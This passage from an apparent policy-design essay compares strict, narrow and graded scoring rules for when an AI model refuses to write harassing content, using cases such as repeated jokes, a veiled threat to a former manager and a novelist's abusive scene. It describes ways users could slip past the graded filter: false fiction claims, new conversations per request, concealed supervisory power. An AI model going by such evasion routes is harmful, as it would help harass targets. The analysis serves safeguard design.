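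Neither list distinguishes the twentieth joke from the first. The strict list protects the colleague by prohibiting even one joke, while the narrow list allows all twenty. Under the narrow list, the result also depends heavily on the joke's subject. It would prohibit one joke about his baldness, because baldness is a physical attribute, but allow any number about his lateness.

For the threat, suppose a man says he knows where his former manager parks and wants a note that will make her afraid to walk to her car. All three policies prohibit writing it. Scoring the request could only introduce error, so a fixed category works better here.

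In the last case, a novelist wants a scene in which a husband humiliates his wife. If the severity is 70, the score is 17.5 (70 × 0.25), and the model writes the scene. Because repetition stays at 1, no fictional passage can score more than 25, and the novelist can request as many as she likes.

The strict list prohibits the scene if a fictional wife counts as an individual. Its drafters could add an exception for fiction, but such exceptions are easy to leave out by mistake. *UniSAFE* (2026), a safety test for models that handle text and images, lets models fictionalise dangerous or illegal acts under certain conditions, but its entry on insults has no such exception.

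### Where the graded policy errs

The exception for fiction has the same weakness as a fiction discount on a running total. If a man falsely says that thirty cruel messages to his former wife are for a novel, each may score 17.5 and the model will write them all. The strict list would have blocked the first message. The developer could remove the discount when a passage looks like a text message or contains a real person's details, but novelists who tell stories through text messages or borrow details from life would lose it too.

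The policy can also interrupt harmless requests. Suppose the colleague is retiring and has asked his friends for a roast. A user who requests twenty jokes without mentioning the party will get a question at the sixth. The developer could extend the discount to jokes the target welcomes, so that if she explains, the twentieth would score only 25. But a bully could give the same explanation, and the model couldn't check it.

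The repetition factor depends on a record of earlier conversations. Without one, a user who starts a new conversation for each joke scores 5 every time, and the graded policy gives the same results as the narrow list.

Even with a complete record of past requests, the policy is too lenient on some slow harassment. Suppose a supervisor asks every week for a new way to tell the only woman on his team that women cannot handle numbers, and each remark has a severity of 4. He makes four or five such requests in thirty days. His power over her raises the score to between 32 and 40, which produces caution but never refusal. If he doesn't mention that he is her supervisor, the score never exceeds 20, and the model will help him for years. Counting requests over a longer period would catch him, but it would require keeping everyone's records for longer.

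Multiplying the factors also compounds any errors in them. If the model rates each joke about lateness at 10 instead of 5, it refuses the sixth joke instead of the twelfth. If it also misidentifies the user as the colleague's boss, it refuses the third.

The most dangerous mistake is to miss a threat. Suppose the man with the grudge asks for a friendly note to his former manager that mentions how dark it gets where she parks. Taken at face value, the note might have a severity of 1, below the floor. The fixed limit applies only if the model recognises the threat, and the note may look harmless unless he has already mentioned the grudge.
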